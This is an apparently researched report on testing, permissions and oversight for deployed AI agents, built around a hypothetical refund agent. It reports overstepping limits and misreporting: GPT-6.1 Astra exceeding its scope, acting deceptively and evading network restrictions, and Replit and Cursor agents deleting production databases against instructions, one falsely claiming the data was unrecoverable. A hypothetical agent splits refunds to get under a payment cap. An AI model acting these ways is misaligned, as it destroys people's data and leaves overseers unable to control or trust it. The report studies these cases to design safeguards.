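A test of moderate size can support a claim of moderate reliability, but claims of very high reliability need a lot of cases. Suppose an agent's true reliability is exactly 99%. The chance that it gets 299 independent cases in a row right is 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. An agent that completes 299 representative cases without a failure has therefore supported a claim of at least 99% reliability at 95% confidence. The general formula for a test with no failures is

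*n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln *R*

where *R* is the reliability claimed. For 99.9%, it gives 2,995 cases. As a rule of thumb, the number is three divided by the acceptable failure rate.

The refund agent handles 299 requests in about two days and 2,995 in three weeks, so collecting requests is easy, but establishing the right answer for each one takes a lot of work.

These are the smallest tests that can show an agent is reliable enough, and good agents often fail them. An agent with a true reliability of 99.5% has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 cases without a failure. If the retailer wants to allow one failure, it needs 473 cases to support the same claim, and it must decide this before the test. If it starts with 299 cases, sees a failure and keeps going until the figures look good, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

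Confirming that a plan meets its target takes far more test cases when its expected reliability is only slightly above the target. The plan with informative scores has an expected reliability of 97.15% against a target of 97%. If the retailer tested it on 1,000 requests and the results matched expectations exactly, READY's lower bound would be about 96.2%, and the plan would fail. The retailer would need roughly 30,000 requests, more than half a year's supply, to confirm that the plan meets the target. It would do better to have staff review more requests than the minimum.

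The count includes only independent cases. Running 100 requests three times each still gives 100 cases, because repeated runs show only how consistent the agent is on those requests. Chatrath and colleagues make the same point about related cases. If one customer sent 50 of the 299 requests, the agent may get all 50 right or all 50 wrong for the same reason, so the analysis should treat them as a group.

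Testing many candidates also weakens the evidence. An agent that falls just short of the target has up to a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the retailer tested ten such agents on separate samples, the chance that at least one passed could reach 40%. A pass under READY applies to one policy and one target chosen in advance, so a deployer that compares several needs a stricter statistical test.

Tests are usually too small to show that severe failures are very rare. Supporting a rate below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 cases with no severe failures. If a deployer also sets a limit on Conditional Value at Risk, the average loss in the worst cases, Chatrath and colleagues say the verdict should be "insufficient evidence" when the sample contains too few bad cases to estimate it. For the retailer, a payment cap is a more practical protection than a test of 30,000 cases.

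### Readiness checklists

A statistical test covers only what the deployer thought to measure. Checklists cover practical conditions that the test won't reveal, such as whether anyone can switch the agent off and whether the payment system records which refunds the agent made.

Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, offer one that covers the time before deployment, the early weeks and long-term use. Before deployment, it asks whether the organisation:

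- records each run in full, including the agent's tool calls and what they returned
- knows the likely failures in its own line of work, from having experts read a sample of runs
- has written acceptance criteria for correctness, safety and compliance
- has tested the whole process in a copy of the real environment, including the changes the agent makes to files and databases
- has decided which actions need approval beforehand, which need review afterwards and which need neither, and can undo the agent's work

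Records are emphasized because an agent's failures can be hard to trace. Huo and colleagues point out that a poor decision at the seventh step may have no visible effect until the fiftieth, and that even the best current methods often fail to identify the step where a run went wrong. If a refund agent pays the wrong customer, the retailer needs the record to find out whether the agent misread the message, opened the wrong order or received bad data from the database.

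According to the checklist, a released agent should have automatic alerts for unusual sequences of tool calls or repeated failures, a way for users to report problems, and a way to try correcting a run before abandoning it. A refund agent should retry only steps that it can safely repeat, since retrying a payment could pay the customer twice.

Huo and colleagues' method can't eliminate risk, despite the "risk-free" in their paper's title, because a deployer could answer yes to every question on the checklist and still have an unreliable agent. The checklist covers whether acceptance criteria exist but not how strict they should be. It also covers how thoroughly the organisation has tested, although Huo and colleagues concede that there is no accepted measure of thoroughness for agents. They cite a study of open-source agent projects in which only about 7–8% of tests dealt with matters such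 as security, speed and recovery from faults.

Chatrath and colleagues give a shorter list for checking the test itself. Someone who did not build the test should confirm that the cases represent the real work, that the scoring can be reproduced, that the agent had no access to the answers, and that nobody used the held-out cases to choose the policy. The third check would have caught the GAIA agents that found the answers in an open folder.

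### Trial running and staged release

Before the agent makes any payments, the retailer can run it alongside staff, who handle every request as usual. The agent receives the same requests and records what it would have done, but its decisions trigger no payments. This tests the agent on current requests, with current data and tools, at no risk to customers.

The retailer shouldn't treat the staff's decisions as the right answers, because staff make mistakes too. If the agent is wrong on 10% of requests and staff are independently wrong on 2%, and each request has only two possible outcomes, they will disagree on about 116 of 1,000. Treating staff as always right would make the agent's measured accuracy 88.4% instead of 90%. A supervisor could settle the 116 disagreements, which is much less work than judging all 1,000, but would miss about two requests on which staff and agent made the same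 mistake. These shared mistakes would be more common if both tend to misread the same rule, so the supervisor should also check a sample of the requests on which they agree.

A silent trial can't show how customers would have responded to the agent. If the agent would have asked for a photograph of a damaged item, for example, nobody knows what the customer would have sent. The trial also doesn't measure review success, because staff never see the agent's proposals. The retailer could measure that in a further trial where the agent drafts each decision and an employee approves or corrects it before any money moves. A supervisor would then judge the final decisions. The measured value would replace the one READY assumes, as Chatrath and colleagues recommend for future evaluations.

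In a staged release, the agent starts with a small share of the work and receives more as its record grows. If the retailer begins with 5% of requests, or 50 a week, an unexpected fault could harm at most 50 customers before the first weekly review. But collecting evidence from 299 cases would take six weeks, and a severe failure that happens once in 10,000 requests has only a 3% chance of appearing in that time. A staged release therefore does more to limit the harm from common faults than to rule out rare ones.

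The retailer could choose the 5% at random or start with an easy category, such as simple returns below $50. Starting with easy requests is safer, but success on them is weak evidence that the agent can handle disputes, so the retailer would need separate evidence before assigning it those.

Monitoring helps a staged release only if somebody can act on what it finds. Pan and colleagues want the response to match the severity of the problem, from more detailed logging to a pause, a request for human confirmation, a blocked action or complete isolation of the system. They suggest measuring how long it takes to detect a problem and how long it takes to contain it. Containment can take much longer than detection. On 20 September 2026, an agent that OpenAI was training evaded its network restrictions. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, monitoring alerted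 the company after 15 minutes, but the training run stopped only about two and a half hours later. If the refund agent's requests were spread evenly over a 40-hour working week, it would handle more than 60 of them in that time.

Records from real use are also easy to misread. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 cases in which self-driving cars from four companies left autonomous mode during tests on Californian roads. In a model that treated these events as independent, Waymo's rate per mile appeared to be falling by about 2% a month. But the events varied more than that model allowed, and after a correction for this, the decline was no longer distinguishable from zero. A retailer that compares weekly error counts before and after a repair could make the same mistake. If errors come in bursts, a few good weeks don't prove that the repair worked. The retailer also needs to divide the errors by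 the number of requests, or a quiet month will look like an improvement.

### Testing again after a change

A passing result applies to the version of the agent that was tested. The work a change requires depends on what changed, and Chatrath and colleagues distinguish three situations.

The saved runs remain valid if only the deployer's assumptions change. A retailer that raises its target from 97% to 97.5%, or discovers that its reviewers are less accurate than it thought, can calculate a new threshold without running the agent again. It would still need new held-out cases if it had already seen the results of the old ones.

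If the retailer changes its definition of success, it may be able to rescore the saved runs. For example, if it decides that a refund without an identity check counts as a failure, it can apply the new rule to old runs as long as the records show whether the check took place. Otherwise, the agent has to repeat the cases.

If the model, scaffold, tools or workload change materially, the agent has to be tested again. Pan and colleagues add the prompt and the written policy to this list. They retest only the parts that a change affects, but with a language model it can be hard to know which parts those are.

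The scaffold alone can make a large difference to an agent's performance. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 94 tasks from seven companies that use agents in their main business. The same model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 64.4 out of 100 in Anthropic's Claude Code and 53.5 in OpenAI's Codex. A deployer that switches scaffolds therefore can't rely on its old test results, even if the model stays the same.

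Newer models aren't reliably better for a particular job either. Lu and colleagues also surveyed 27 companies that make AI products, and 63% had little confidence that model updates improved their products. At about 70%, developers did the testing as a side task. The sample is small, but it suggests many firms change models without knowing the effect.

A change in workload can happen without any action by the deployer, so it is easier to miss. A rise in the share of disputes lowers the refund agent's accuracy even if the agent hasn't changed. If that share doubles, the retailer can quickly estimate the new accuracy by giving disputes twice their former weight in the old results. This works only if the new disputes resemble the old ones. If they come from a new product line or a new kind of fraud, the agent needs a new test. Chatrath and colleagues leave open how a deployer should detect such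 changes and how large a change must be to require a new test. The retailer would have to set its own trigger, for example a retest whenever the monthly share of disputes moves by more than five percentage points.

Readiness is especially hard to judge for agents that learn from experience. Huo and colleagues recommend storing lessons from past runs and adding them to the agent's instructions, memory or tools, but each addition changes the system that passed the test. Pan and colleagues would treat the changed agent as a new version that has to qualify again. The retailer could do both by collecting lessons continuously but adding them only once a month, and testing the agent each time.

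### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

Model developers face a similar decision before a release. In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex for complex work with less human help. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in the company's own tests, the model sometimes went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. It also behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, and in some tests it did not accurately report what it had done. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on how it communicated its work to users.

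The model had improved in other ways. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it was less prone to stop before finishing a task, a fault that OpenAI calls "model laziness". However, it could also carry on without asking permission and use outside tools or services when that was unsafe. Jain said it was difficult to balance persistence with staying in scope. The two conflict because an agent that meets an obstacle, such as a locked file, can either stop and ask or look for a way round it. Training that discourages stopping may also encourage the agent to bypass obstacles that somebody put there on purpose.

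OpenAI's decision looks more like applying a fixed minimum standard than weighing errors against benefits, since better performance on tasks did not make up for worse behaviour. The remarks Rai quotes contain no failure rates or thresholds, so outsiders can't judge from them how strict the standard was. OpenAI planned to investigate the cause and keep refining the underlying model, and Digital Trends expected the work might contribute to later versions of GPT-6.

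A deployer can't rely on the developer to catch every problem of this kind, because a developer doesn't know what each deployer permits. Suppose a new model raises the refund agent's accuracy from 90% to 94%, but on ten requests a week it splits an $800 refund into two payments of $400 to avoid the $500 limit. The customers receive the correct amount. Those ten requests count as successes if the retailer defines success only by the amount refunded, but as failures if it also requires the agent to stay within its permissions. The retailer might then reject the new model, or have the payment system add up all refunds on an order before applying the limit.

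## How much should an agent be allowed to do without asking?

An agent's permissions determine how much damage its mistakes can do. Since the 1970s, researchers have devised scales for how much to leave to a machine. The machines at that time were remotely operated undersea vehicles.

### From ten levels to four stages

In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied how people and computers should share control of remotely operated undersea vehicles. They described ten levels of automation, from full control by a person to full control by the computer. For the near future, they favoured modest computer assistance, with people still doing the planning and making the main decisions.

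In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided a job into four stages, each with its own level of automation: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For example, the retailer might let the agent find the order and compare it with the refund rules by itself, have it recommend a decision, and leave the payment to an employee. A single number on a ten-point scale can't describe that arrangement. The researchers also judged a design first by its effects on people, such as their workload, complacency and loss of skill, and then by the machine's reliability and the consequences of its actions.

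In a 2020 article on STS Roundtable, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects that a single scale assumes more automation must mean less human control. A payment system that holds every refund for an hour, for example, can automate the whole job and still give staff more control than one that sends the money immediately. Shneiderman also quotes Sheridan's later remark that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.

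### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy for agents built on language models, based on the role left to the user. Feng and colleagues define autonomy as how far an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and treat it as a choice that developers can make separately from the agent's capability.

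In their definition, the user is whoever makes the initial request, whether a person or another agent. Taken literally, this makes the customer the user of a refund agent, and a customer who approves her own refund is no safeguard. An employee therefore has to fill the role here. Suppose a customer wants $140 back for a coat that she says arrived torn:

- **Operator (level 1).** The employee runs the case. She opens the message, decides what to check and makes the payment. The agent summarises the rule on damaged goods when she asks, and may suggest a next step.
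- **Collaborator (level 2).** The agent proposes a plan and the employee edits it. The agent looks up the order while she examines the customer's photograph. She can rewrite its work or take over at any time.
- **Consultant (level 3).** The agent leads the work and asks the employee for advice, for example on whether the tear looks like ordinary wear. She can pause it and request changes, but she may have no way to edit the result herself.
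- **Approver (level 4).** The agent handles the case and contacts the employee only if it gets stuck, lacks a password or reaches an action that needs approval. If the retailer requires approval above $100, she has to confirm this refund.
- **Observer (level 5).** The agent pays the refund. The employee can read a log of what it did, but her only control is a switch that turns the agent off.

Feng and colleagues don't regard the higher levels as better. They think level 1 suits high-stakes expert work and level 4 suits work with many small decisions. They say the risks of level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases. Level 5 may be justified in a closed environment, or where human intervention would worsen the results.

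They also propose certificates that state the highest level at which an agent may operate. An outside body would issue each certificate, and the developer would have to renew it whenever the agent or its environment changed. To find an agent's level, an evaluator would first run it alone, then gradually add human help until its success rate reached a threshold.

That test measures how much help an agent needs, which depends on its capability, so it doesn't quite measure what the certificate describes. The refund agent, which is right on 90% of requests by itself, would be level 5 with a threshold of 85% but a lower level with a threshold of 95%, even though the retailer had not changed its permissions.

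### Capability, permission and reach

In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe a scheme they designed for internal reviews at ExxonMobil, where they all work. It gives each agent two ratings. The capability level, from C1 to C5, describes what the agent can do, and the Allowed Autonomy Level, from A1 to A5, describes what the company permits it to do. Reviewers assess capability first, which sets an upper limit on permission. If the risk at that limit is unacceptable, they lower the permitted level until the risk is acceptable. If it is unacceptable even at A1, the company has to redesign the system.

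Two of ExxonMobil's systems operate one level below their capability. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. Its capability is C4 because it can plan and carry out the whole job, but a bad repair could corrupt other data, so a person supervises it at A3. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. Its capability is C3, but it only gives advice, at A2, because its conclusions are hard to check against an independent source and engineers can't undo a wrong choice of equipment once it is down a well.

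These examples show the company's reasoning, but Zheng and colleagues report no error or accident rates that would show whether it chose the right levels. The scheme also relies on each organisation's existing risk assessment to answer the hardest question, which is whether the risk is acceptable.

Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, keep Feng and colleagues' five roles but add a separate scale for an agent's reach, which they call agency. The scale runs from agents that work only from the text they receive to agents that can make payments or change official records. They stress that whether people can undo an action depends on the action, not on who approved it. For example, a $2,000 payment is no easier to recover if a supervisor signed off on it.

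The three schemes all have five levels, but the numbers mean different things.

| Level | Person's role (Feng and colleagues) | Permitted autonomy (Zheng and colleagues) | Reach (Safin and Balta) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Does single tasks when called | Works only from supplied text |
| 2 | Collaborator | Advises, while people act | Uses safe local tools |
| 3 | Consultant | Acts under supervision | Reads outside sources |
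| 4 | Approver | Pursues set goals without approval of each step | Makes changes that are cheap to undo |
| 5 | Observer | Acts by itself within set policies | Makes changes that are costly to undo |

All three groups of researchers agree that a capable agent need not have much autonomy. They also expect people to stay more involved when an agent's actions have serious consequences.

The schemes differ in what some levels permit. At Feng and colleagues' level 4, the agent needs approval for a $2,000 refund if the retailer has listed it as consequential. At A4, the agent may pay it without asking, because people set goals and limits beforehand and don't approve individual actions. A retailer buying a "level 4" agent would need to know which scheme the seller was using.

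Researchers also disagree about how much autonomy to give agents with modest capability. Feng and colleagues would let such an agent work alone on simple, well-defined tasks. Zheng and colleagues say something similar in their text, but their table of levels caps a C1 system at A1, where it acts only when a person calls it. Under that table, a simple program could not automatically acknowledge each refund request, even though the worst it could do is send an unnecessary email.

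Safin and Balta also criticise Feng and colleagues for treating autonomy and reach as independent. They argue that people correct fewer errors as autonomy rises, so a very autonomous agent needs a shorter reach. The two positions can be reconciled, because a developer can set autonomy and reach separately, as Feng and colleagues say, even though some combinations are unwise. Safin and Balta illustrate the relationship with curves based on judgement, not data, so a retailer can't use them to work out how far to reduce an agent's reach for each step up in autonomy.

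Giving a whole agent a single level leaves out most of what the retailer needs to decide. The refund agent could sensibly work as if at level 5 when reading orders and at level 4 when paying large refunds, so no single level describes both tasks. Even Safin and Balta's separate scale for reach puts a $20 payment and a $2,000 payment in the same category. The definitions of the levels also don't cover how often an agent acts. Lassiter and Bent list learning as a separate dimension from autonomy, so an agent that stores lessons from past cases may behave differently next month at the same level.

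Levels are still useful as a summary. Zheng and colleagues wanted a scheme that lawyers and risk managers could apply, not only engineers, and five levels are easier to discuss than a list of every tool an agent can use. An organisation could set a maximum level for the agent and then decide permissions for each action within that level.

### A rule for individual actions

Four properties of an action help determine whether an agent should take it without asking: whether people can undo it, how bad the worst result is, whether anyone would notice an error in time, and how often the agent does it.

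Being able to undo an action helps only if someone notices the error soon enough. Zheng and colleagues describe the repairs that ExxonMobil's data system makes as reversible, but warn that a bad repair could lower the quality of the data without anyone noticing.

Let *e* be the chance that the agent takes the action wrongly, *L* the loss if the error stands, and *r* the chance that someone notices and reverses it in time. The loss should include what customers lose. If the agent acts alone, the expected loss per action is *e* × (1 − *r*) × *L*. Now suppose an employee has to approve the action first. Each approval costs *c*, and she catches a share *k* of the errors. Leaving aside delays, approval is worth its cost when

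*k* × *e* × (1 − *r*) × *L* > *c*

This formula leaves out frequency because doubling the number of actions doubles both the losses and the cost of approval. Frequency still matters for two reasons. A single fault may affect every payment in a day, so the number of payments determines how much the retailer could lose before anyone stops the agent. Staff also have limited hours for approvals.

Because the formula works only for losses that have a price and a limit, the retailer could combine it with a fixed limit in the following rule:

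1. If the worst result is unacceptable and people could not reliably reverse it in time, the agent may not take the action alone. The retailer can remove the agent's access, have another system require a person's approval, or change the action so that people can undo it.
2. If people would reliably notice and reverse an error at little cost, the agent may act alone.
3. In all other cases, the retailer uses the formula to decide whether approval is worthwhile.
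4. Wherever the agent acts alone on something that could cause a loss, another system limits how much it can do in a day.

The table applies the rule to five actions, with invented frequencies.

| Action | Can people undo it? | Worst result | Would anyone notice in time? | Times a week | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading an order | Nobody can take back disclosed data | A stranger gets a customer's address | Often not | 1,000 | Alone, but only that customer's orders |
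| Drafting a reply | Yes | Wasted time | Yes, if staff read it before sending | 1,000 | Alone |
| Paying $20 | Seldom worth trying | $20 lost | In an audit | 600 | Alone for simple returns, with a daily limit |
| Paying $2,000 | Probably not | $2,000 lost | Perhaps too late | 10 | After approval |
| Deleting a record | Only if a copy exists | Permanent loss of data | Often not | Almost never | None |

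Safin and Balta consider an autonomous agent with read-only access fairly safe because reading changes nothing. But the refund agent also writes to customers, so it could send one customer's address to another. A person would need 33 hours a week to approve 1,000 readings at two minutes each. It takes less work to have the database return only orders that belong to the customer making the request. Safin and Balta call this kind of restriction, which the tool itself enforces, tool fencing.

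Drafting a reply is safe as long as sending it is a separate action. In one example, Safin and Balta count sending documents to departments of a public organisation as reversible, because staff who receive a misdirected document can correct the error. A customer who receives a wrong statement about refunds usually can't correct it, as the Air Canada case showed. The agent could send acknowledgements by itself, while replies that promise or refuse money go through the process that governs the payment.

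The retailer can apply the formula to the $20 payment. An employee costs $8 for the six minutes it takes to handle a request, so a two-minute check costs about $2.67. The agent gets 5% of simple returns wrong. If the retailer recovers none of the $20 after an error, the expected loss is $1 per payment, so a check isn't worthwhile even if the employee catches every error. But the agent gets 30% of disputes wrong, which makes the expected loss on a $20 dispute $6. Checking those is worthwhile if staff catch more than 44% of the errors.

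The 600 small payments total $12,000 a week, or $2,400 a day over five days. A daily limit of $3,000 would let the agent do its normal work, but would stop the payments within the day if a fault made it pay everyone who wrote in.

A $2,000 payment needs approval under almost any assumptions. If staff catch 80% of errors, which they may not, checking these payments is worth the cost as long as the agent gets at least one in 600 wrong. Approving ten payments a week takes only 20 minutes a week.

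The same calculation suggests that the retailer's existing $500 limit may be too high. If staff catch 80% of errors and each error loses the whole payment, it is worth having them approve simple returns of about $67 or more. If only one error in five loses the whole payment and the rest cost nothing, the threshold rises to about $333. The retailer would need better evidence about its large payments to justify a $500 limit.

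Finally, the refund agent never needs to delete records, so it should have no tool that can. When an agent does need to delete a record, the system can hide it first and erase it only after a delay. Safin and Balta call the general method write staging. The agent makes a provisional change, which has no permanent effect until a separate step confirms it.

The rule can fail when actions that are harmless separately do damage together, as when an agent splits a large refund into smaller ones to stay under a limit. Limits therefore have to apply to totals. The payment system also has to classify each action by facts it can check, like the amount, because an agent may not reliably recognise which of its own actions are consequential, as Feng and colleagues warn.

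### Two losses of production data

On 18 July 2025, SaaStr founder Jason Lemkin, who had been experimenting with Replit's coding agent, posted that it had deleted SaaStr's entire production database, the live data that the business used. According to Ground News' *Replit CEO Apologizes, Rolls Out New Safeguards After AI Deletes Production Database* (2025), an aggregator's summary of press reports, the loss affected data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

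Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. According to SFist (2025), the agent also had instructions to show all proposed changes before making them. Both limits existed only as written instructions. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed in a post reproduced by NDTV that an agent working in development had deleted production data. He called this unacceptable and said it should never be possible. Replit then began to separate development and production databases automatically. Fortune (2025) reports that the company also improved its tools for restoring data and added a mode in which the agent can only plan.

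Lemkin got his data back, although the agent had told him this was impossible. He wrote in a later post, reproduced by LatestLY, that the rollback had worked.

The second loss hit PocketOS, a small company whose software runs reservations and payments for car rental businesses. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates it to 24 April 2026. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described it in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which he wrote while the data was still missing. He says that the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it deleted the production database and its backups in nine seconds. The newest backup PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the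 day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

The agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them. The wording Crane quotes concerns commands for managing code and does not mention databases. He concludes that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing", and that the enforcement has to be in the systems an agent connects to.

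Railway, the company that hosted the database, largely accepted this point. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes for Railway that people who deleted data through its website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but deletions requested by software took effect immediately. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both. It also recovered all of PocketOS's data. In *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, Leib (2026) reports that Crane confirmed the recovery and that the disruption lasted about 30 hours.

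Crane and Railway disagree about whether the agent's access could have been restricted. Crane says Railway offered no way to limit access to particular operations. Abdelwahab says narrower rights existed, but concedes that the setup process didn't make it obvious which to choose. On either account, the agent had much wider access than the task required.

The rule would have forbidden both deletions at the first step. Losing a live database could ruin a business, and neither owner had established that the deletion could be undone. Companies delete their production databases so rarely that requiring a person's approval adds almost no work.

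A stated level of autonomy would have been misleading. Lemkin's instruction to show him every change beforehand made him at least an approver (level 4 or lower in Feng and colleagues' scheme), but the system let the agent act as if he were only an observer.

The hard part of using the rule is listing the right actions. Crane writes that he had no idea the agent's access extended to deleting live data. If he had listed only the actions its task required, deletion would not have been on the list. A deployer has to start with everything an agent's access allows and remove what the task doesn't need.

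After the deletions, neither owner knew whether the data was recoverable. The agent had wrongly told Lemkin that his was lost for good, and Crane was still waiting for an answer from Railway after more than 30 hours. A deployer can test recovery beforehand by restoring a backup, and should keep that backup where the agent can't reach it. Even when the data can be restored, an error may be expensive. PocketOS eventually got every record back, but its customers lost a Saturday's normal business.

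A 48-hour delay is enough for an error like the one at PocketOS, where Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes. It would be too short for the retailer if an agent deleted one customer's order history, because the loss might go unnoticed until the customer asked for a refund weeks later. The retailer would have to keep deleted records for at least as long as customers can make a claim.

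## How do organisations divide the work today?

Organisations tend to give agents short, fixed tasks and have a person check the results. The most detailed evidence for this is a year old, and programmers in particular have since let agents work longer without stopping to ask. In this section, "reliability" refers to the agent alone, because the section covers what people do to make up for the agent's failures.

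### Short workflows with a person at the end

For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams that run agents and surveyed 306 people who build them, between April and November 2025. Fourteen of the teams had an agent in production and six had one in a pilot. The main survey results come from the 86 respondents whose systems had reached production or a pilot.

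Most of these agents took few steps before a person intervened. Of the 60 respondents who answered this question, 68% said their agent took at most ten steps (the paper also gives this as "fewer than 10"), and 47% said fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 teams also fixed the order of the work beforehand. One team's agent, which helps clinicians get approval from insurers, always looks up the patient's cover, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. The agent decides only how to carry out each part.

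The refund agent would fit this pattern if it identified the customer, found the order, applied the rule and set the amount, then waited for an employee to send the money. This would still save labour, which most deployers wanted. In the survey, 80% gave higher productivity as a reason for building an agent and 72% gave fewer hours of human work, but only 12% gave lower risk.

Few of the teams needed an immediate answer, so a person had time to review the agent's output. Of 53 respondents, 66% accepted response times of minutes or longer. Interviewees explained that an agent that takes five minutes is still more than ten times faster than a colleague with other work to do. The main exceptions were voice agents, which have to keep up with a conversation.

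People also did much of the testing. Of the 31 respondents who described how they evaluate their agents, 74% had experts, operators or users check the output, 52% used a language model as a judge, and 42% used fixed rules. The paper's abstract describes the 74% as relying "primarily" on human evaluation, which is too strong because respondents could choose several methods. Still, every interviewed team that used a model as a judge combined it with human review. Typically, the model scored each answer, and experts reviewed those with low scores and a random sample of the rest.

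Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark set, whether their own or someone else's. They relied instead on comparing versions with live users, on feedback and on monitoring. Without test cases, a team can't run the kind of formal qualification test that Chatrath and colleagues propose. Building a set can take months of expert work, and in some jobs it takes a long time to find out whether an answer was right. In insurance, for example, an AI agent's mistake may go unnoticed until a patient's approval is late or somebody loses money.

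In *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who build products on language models and also found that many relied on informal judgement to evaluate them, which some called "vibe checks". Even teams that collected results often couldn't use them to make improvements, because they couldn't tell whether a failure came from the instructions, the retrieval of documents or the model. The researchers regard informal checking as a necessary adaptation to unpredictable models. They also cite an earlier study in which Microsoft teams spent 76.6% of their evaluation effort on manual testing.

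### How teams limit the harm

Reliability was the hardest problem for the deployers in the survey. Of the 29 who ranked their challenges, 38% put technical performance first, a category that also covers speed and scale, and only one put governance first. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues therefore asked how unreliable agents had reached production, and found that teams had restricted what the agents could do.

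Some agents had read-only access. One that investigated faults in live software wrote a report for engineers but couldn't change the software. Agents that did write changes often worked in a sandbox, a closed environment where fixed rules checked the result before anything reached the real system. Other teams gave the agent only a simplified set of commands, or the same access rights as its user. If an employee may approve refunds of only up to $500, an agent with that employee's rights can't issue one for $2,000.

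About 52% of the surveyed agents mainly served the organisation's own employees, and 40% served customers. Interviewees said they had started with employees because mistakes did less harm there and a colleague could step in. Agents that dealt with customers had tighter limits, such as a preset collection of documents, a fixed sequence of actions, and compulsory approval at critical steps.

These measures protect systems from unwanted changes better than they protect data. In the survey, 69% of agents retrieved confidential or sensitive information. Interviewees said they put quality ahead of security, and they expected designs such as read-only access to provide security. However, read-only access doesn't stop an agent from disclosing what it reads.

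### Will people stay in these workflows?

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues think human involvement could last as a deliberate design principle, and that researchers shouldn't treat it only as a temporary constraint. In their account, people supply knowledge of the field and judgement of correctness where no automatic test exists, both of which the agents lack.

Both reasons could weaken as agents and tests improve. The survey describes what teams did with the models of 2025, so it can't show what they would do with a much more reliable agent. Research prototypes in the same survey took many more steps than deployed agents. Deployers may have limited their agents on principle, or the agents may not have been good enough yet.

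The sample also limits what the results can show. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues began with companies in their own professional network, most of the interviewed teams worked in the Americas, and company policy determined who could take part. Even if the 31 people who answered the question on evaluation had been a random sample, the true share using human checks could be anywhere from about 57% to 86%. The study has no comparison group of abandoned agents. Teams whose agents failed may also have used short workflows, so the results don't establish that short workflows made the others succeed. The researchers present their findings as evidence of how teams approach deployment, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

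### Programmers approve less and interrupt more

Later data are most plentiful for coding. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and with models that customers build into their own products. At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless the user switched this off.

New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the agent's next stop. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

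There are other possible explanations. People who reach 750 sessions presumably liked the product, so they may have trusted it more from the start. They may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. Interruptions don't always reflect careful supervision, either. In a sample of 500,000, users most often stepped in to supply missing context or corrections (32%), but in 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

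Most unattended work was brief, with a median turn of about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted over 45 minutes by early January 2026, up from under 25 minutes in late September, although this figure fell somewhat after mid-January. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* found a similar pattern in a separate set of usage records. Sessions were very short on average, but the top 0.1% of agents ran for more than an hour.

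Anthropic argues that its models could handle more autonomy than people give them. For this comparison, it puts the longest one in a thousand turns at about 42 minutes, while METR's 50% time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 is nearly five hours. Anthropic warns that the first figure measures elapsed time and the second measures how difficult a task is for a person. The comparison is also weak because few users can accept work that is wrong half the time. Anthropic also earns money when people use its agents more.

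The same study looked at almost a million individual tool calls by customers' agents. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of them, and only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. Human involvement was higher for the simplest tasks (87%) than for the most complex (67%), perhaps because nobody can approve every step of a long job. A Claude model classified the calls and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the true shares for human involvement are probably lower. But customers' staff may have reviewed work later, where Anthropic couldn't see it. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where people can test work by running the code, which a retailer can't do with a disputed refund.

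In August 2026, Anthropic stopped asking most individual users and small teams to approve each action the agent takes in Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a second automated check examines every action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. If the agent can't make progress after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it goes back to asking the user for approval. In October, Anthropic said it would extend this default to most of its other Claude apps. It still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves before high-stakes changes to production systems.

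The programmer and blogger Simon Willison agrees that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026), he asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety results and prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

People who use the new default may still control the result. In one example chosen by Anthropic, a team at Adobe keeps prices and promotional pages current in more than 90 countries. Its agent builds and checks the pages without asking for permission, and engineers then review the finished changes.

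### Fewer firms plan to release changes without review

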